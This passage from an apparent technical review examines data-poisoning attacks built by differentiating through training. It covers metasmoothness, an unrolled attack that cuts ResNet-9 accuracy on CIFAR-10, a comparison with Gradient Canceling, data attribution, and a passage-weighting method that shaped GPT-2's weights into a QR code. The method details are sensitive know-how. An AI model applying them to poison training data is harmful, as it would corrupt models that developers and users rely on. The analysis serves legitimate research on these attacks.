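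An attack still takes a lot of computation. With k = 10, an attacker who changes the poison 100 times needs about 500 training runs' worth of forward computation, plus the backward passes. That is about five times as many runs as an inverse-Hessian attack needs if it retrains from scratch after every change.

### Why an exact derivative can be useless

A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but an attacker has to make changes large enough to matter. Consider the function

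f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

The function f rises steadily apart from ripples too small to see on an ordinary graph, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. At x = 0.00314, an attacker who computed the derivative exactly would get a slope of about −9 and lower x to increase f, even though raising x by 0.1 would increase f by about 0.1.

Neural network training can produce ripples of this kind. Each backward step multiplies u by I − ηHₜ, which enlarges it along any direction of negative curvature. With a curvature of −0.1 and a step size of 0.01, the factor is 1.001, but over 10,000 steps it compounds to about 22,000. A tiny change to an early batch can then have a huge effect on the final weights, and a slightly larger change may have a quite different effect. Engstrom and colleagues found that, for this reason, the hypergradients of standard training routines often didn't help with optimisation.

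They introduced a measure called metasmoothness to identify training routines where the hypergradient is useful. It takes three training runs: one on the original data, one with the data moved a short distance in some direction, and one with the data moved twice as far. They check whether each parameter moved the same way in both halves of the change. Agreement counts as 1 and a reversal as −1, and the score is an average that gives more weight to parameters that change more. A score near 1 means the initial direction of change still predicts well how the parameters change further along. Measuring metasmoothness doesn't require hypergradients, so a researcher can compare many training routines before starting an attack.

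Some small changes to ResNet-9 made training smoother:

- Making the layers wider.
- Placing batch normalisation, which rescales the values within each batch, before the nonlinear steps instead of after them.
- Scaling down the network's final outputs, which makes its predictions less extreme.

For the poisoning attack, Engstrom and colleagues also replaced max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, so a small change in the input can abruptly switch which value gets through, whereas an average changes gradually. The smoother network was slightly less accurate than a standard one (92.4% versus 92.8% on CIFAR-10), but attacks using hypergradients could do much more damage to smooth training routines than to rough ones.

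### The 2025 poisoning test

Their attacker replaced 1,000 of the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5% of the training set. This is slightly less than the 2.9% share that results from adding poisoned images equal to 3% of the clean set. The attacker optimised both pixels and labels, keeping pixel values within the valid range. The attack reduced the smooth ResNet-9's accuracy from 92.4% to 78%.

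The attacker needs a smooth stand-in for the victim's training to compute the poison, but a victim has no reason to train that way. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained a standard ResNet-9 on the finished poison. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so the poison kept about 70% of its effect even without smooth training.

They also ran Gradient Canceling, which reduced accuracy by less than one point, although Lu and colleagues had reported much more damage with the same method:

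| Attack | Victim | Poison | Pixels had to be valid | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Canceling | ResNet-18 | 3% added | No | 13.73 |
| Gradient Canceling | ResNet-9 | 2.5% replaced | Yes | Under 1 |
| Unrolling | ResNet-9, smooth | 2.5% replaced | Yes | 14.4 |
| Unrolling | ResNet-9, standard | 2.5% replaced | Yes | 10.2 |

The limit on pixel values most likely explains the difference, because extreme pixel values are an easy way to produce the large gradients that Gradient Canceling needs. Each step of unrolling starts from the model trained on the current poisoned images and changes those images to do more damage while keeping them valid, without having to reach a target.

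I doubt the pixel limit explains everything, though. On MNIST, clipping removed at most about half of Gradient Canceling's damage. The same proportion on CIFAR-10 would have left a loss of about 7 or 8 points, but the actual loss was less than one. Clipping may matter more for colour photographs than for digits, or the target model, the network and the training routine may account for the rest. Researchers also seldom tune a baseline as carefully as their own method.

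The unrolled attack had two advantages that many real attackers would lack. It could change labels, which someone who posts images for others to label cannot do. Random label flips barely affected ResNet-18 in earlier tests, so label changes alone are unlikely to explain a loss of 14, but carefully chosen flips may have made the altered pixels more harmful. The attacker also knew the victim's training procedure. The transfer to standard training relaxed this assumption only a little, because the victim was still a ResNet-9, and poison is often much less effective when the architecture changes.

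Even with these reservations, the result weakens the idea that deep networks naturally resist small amounts of bad data. Accuracy fell by nearly six times the poisoned share on the smooth network and about four times on the standard one, with valid images in both cases. TGDA reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by less than twice its 3% budget.

### Predictions, larger models and text

Researchers have since measured how well exact hypergradients predict the results of retraining. *MAGIC* (2025) uses REPLAY to differentiate a test loss with respect to the weight of every training example. This predicts how removing examples would change the loss, which influence functions were also meant to do. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) checked these predictions against 300 retrained models for each amount of data removed. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10,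 the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.91 when they removed a random 1% of the training images and 0.78 when they removed 5%. The predictions are linear approximations, so they would be expected to get worse as more data is removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 short passages, the correlation was above 0.99 in both cases.

These figures are far better than the ones for influence functions in deep networks, where the best earlier score for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 was 0.6, from ASTRA with averaging. However, the earlier test removed half the data and averaged over random seeds, while Chen and colleagues kept the starting weights, the batch order and every other random choice the same when they retrained. An attacker can't count on those choices staying the same. *MAGIC* points out that averaging the predictions over several seeds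 gives a prediction of the average model. An attacker could do this too, but each extra seed requires another pass through training.

The main drawback for someone who wants to explain many separate predictions is that each one needs its own replay. An availability attacker needs only one. Chen and colleagues note that a single replay can handle any weighted sum of test losses, and the average validation loss is such a sum. That replay gives the derivative for every poisoned image at once, just as one solution of Hv = g did for the inverse-Hessian attack.

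Most of the follow-up work has used unrolling to choose or weight training data, not to poison it. *GUILD* (2026) uses REPLAY to estimate which recorded demonstrations would most help a robot learn a task. Driss and colleagues learned weights for the examples used to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. On held-out science, mathematics and coding questions, the learned weights gave a 15% lower loss than equal weights. The loss was 0.578, against 0.619 for the best of the methods that keep only the examples with the best influence-type scores. Weights learned with small models also helped substantially larger ones. Poison might transfer to larger models in the same way, which would let an attacker do the demanding calculations on a small model. This is uncertain, because an optimised image is much more complex than a weight on an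 existing example.

Unrolling is also still used to poison smaller models. The attack in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) replaces some of a regression model's training points. In each round, it trains the model from its starting weights, differentiates back through all the training steps, and adjusts the inputs and target values of the poisoned points.

Text is harder to poison this way because an attacker can't move a word slightly in a harmful direction. Thrush and colleagues avoided this problem by differentiating with respect to the weight of each passage instead of its content. Their generator writes a set of passages, a target model trains on them, and the derivative for each passage shows whether giving it more weight would bring the target model closer to the goal. That derivative is the passage's reward, and reinforcement learning makes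 the generator more likely to write passages with high rewards. Giving the whole set a single score instead would require a separate training run for every reward, which could take thousands of times more compute.

The method gave them surprisingly fine control. Ordinary training on paraphrased Wikipedia articles made a 21-by-21 block of GPT-2's weights form a QR code. They did not try to cause a general loss of accuracy, but the method can be applied to any goal that is a differentiable function of the trained model, such as validation loss. Because of computing limits, they differentiated through 96 training steps only for GPT-2, and used a single step for Llama 3.2, a larger and more recent model.
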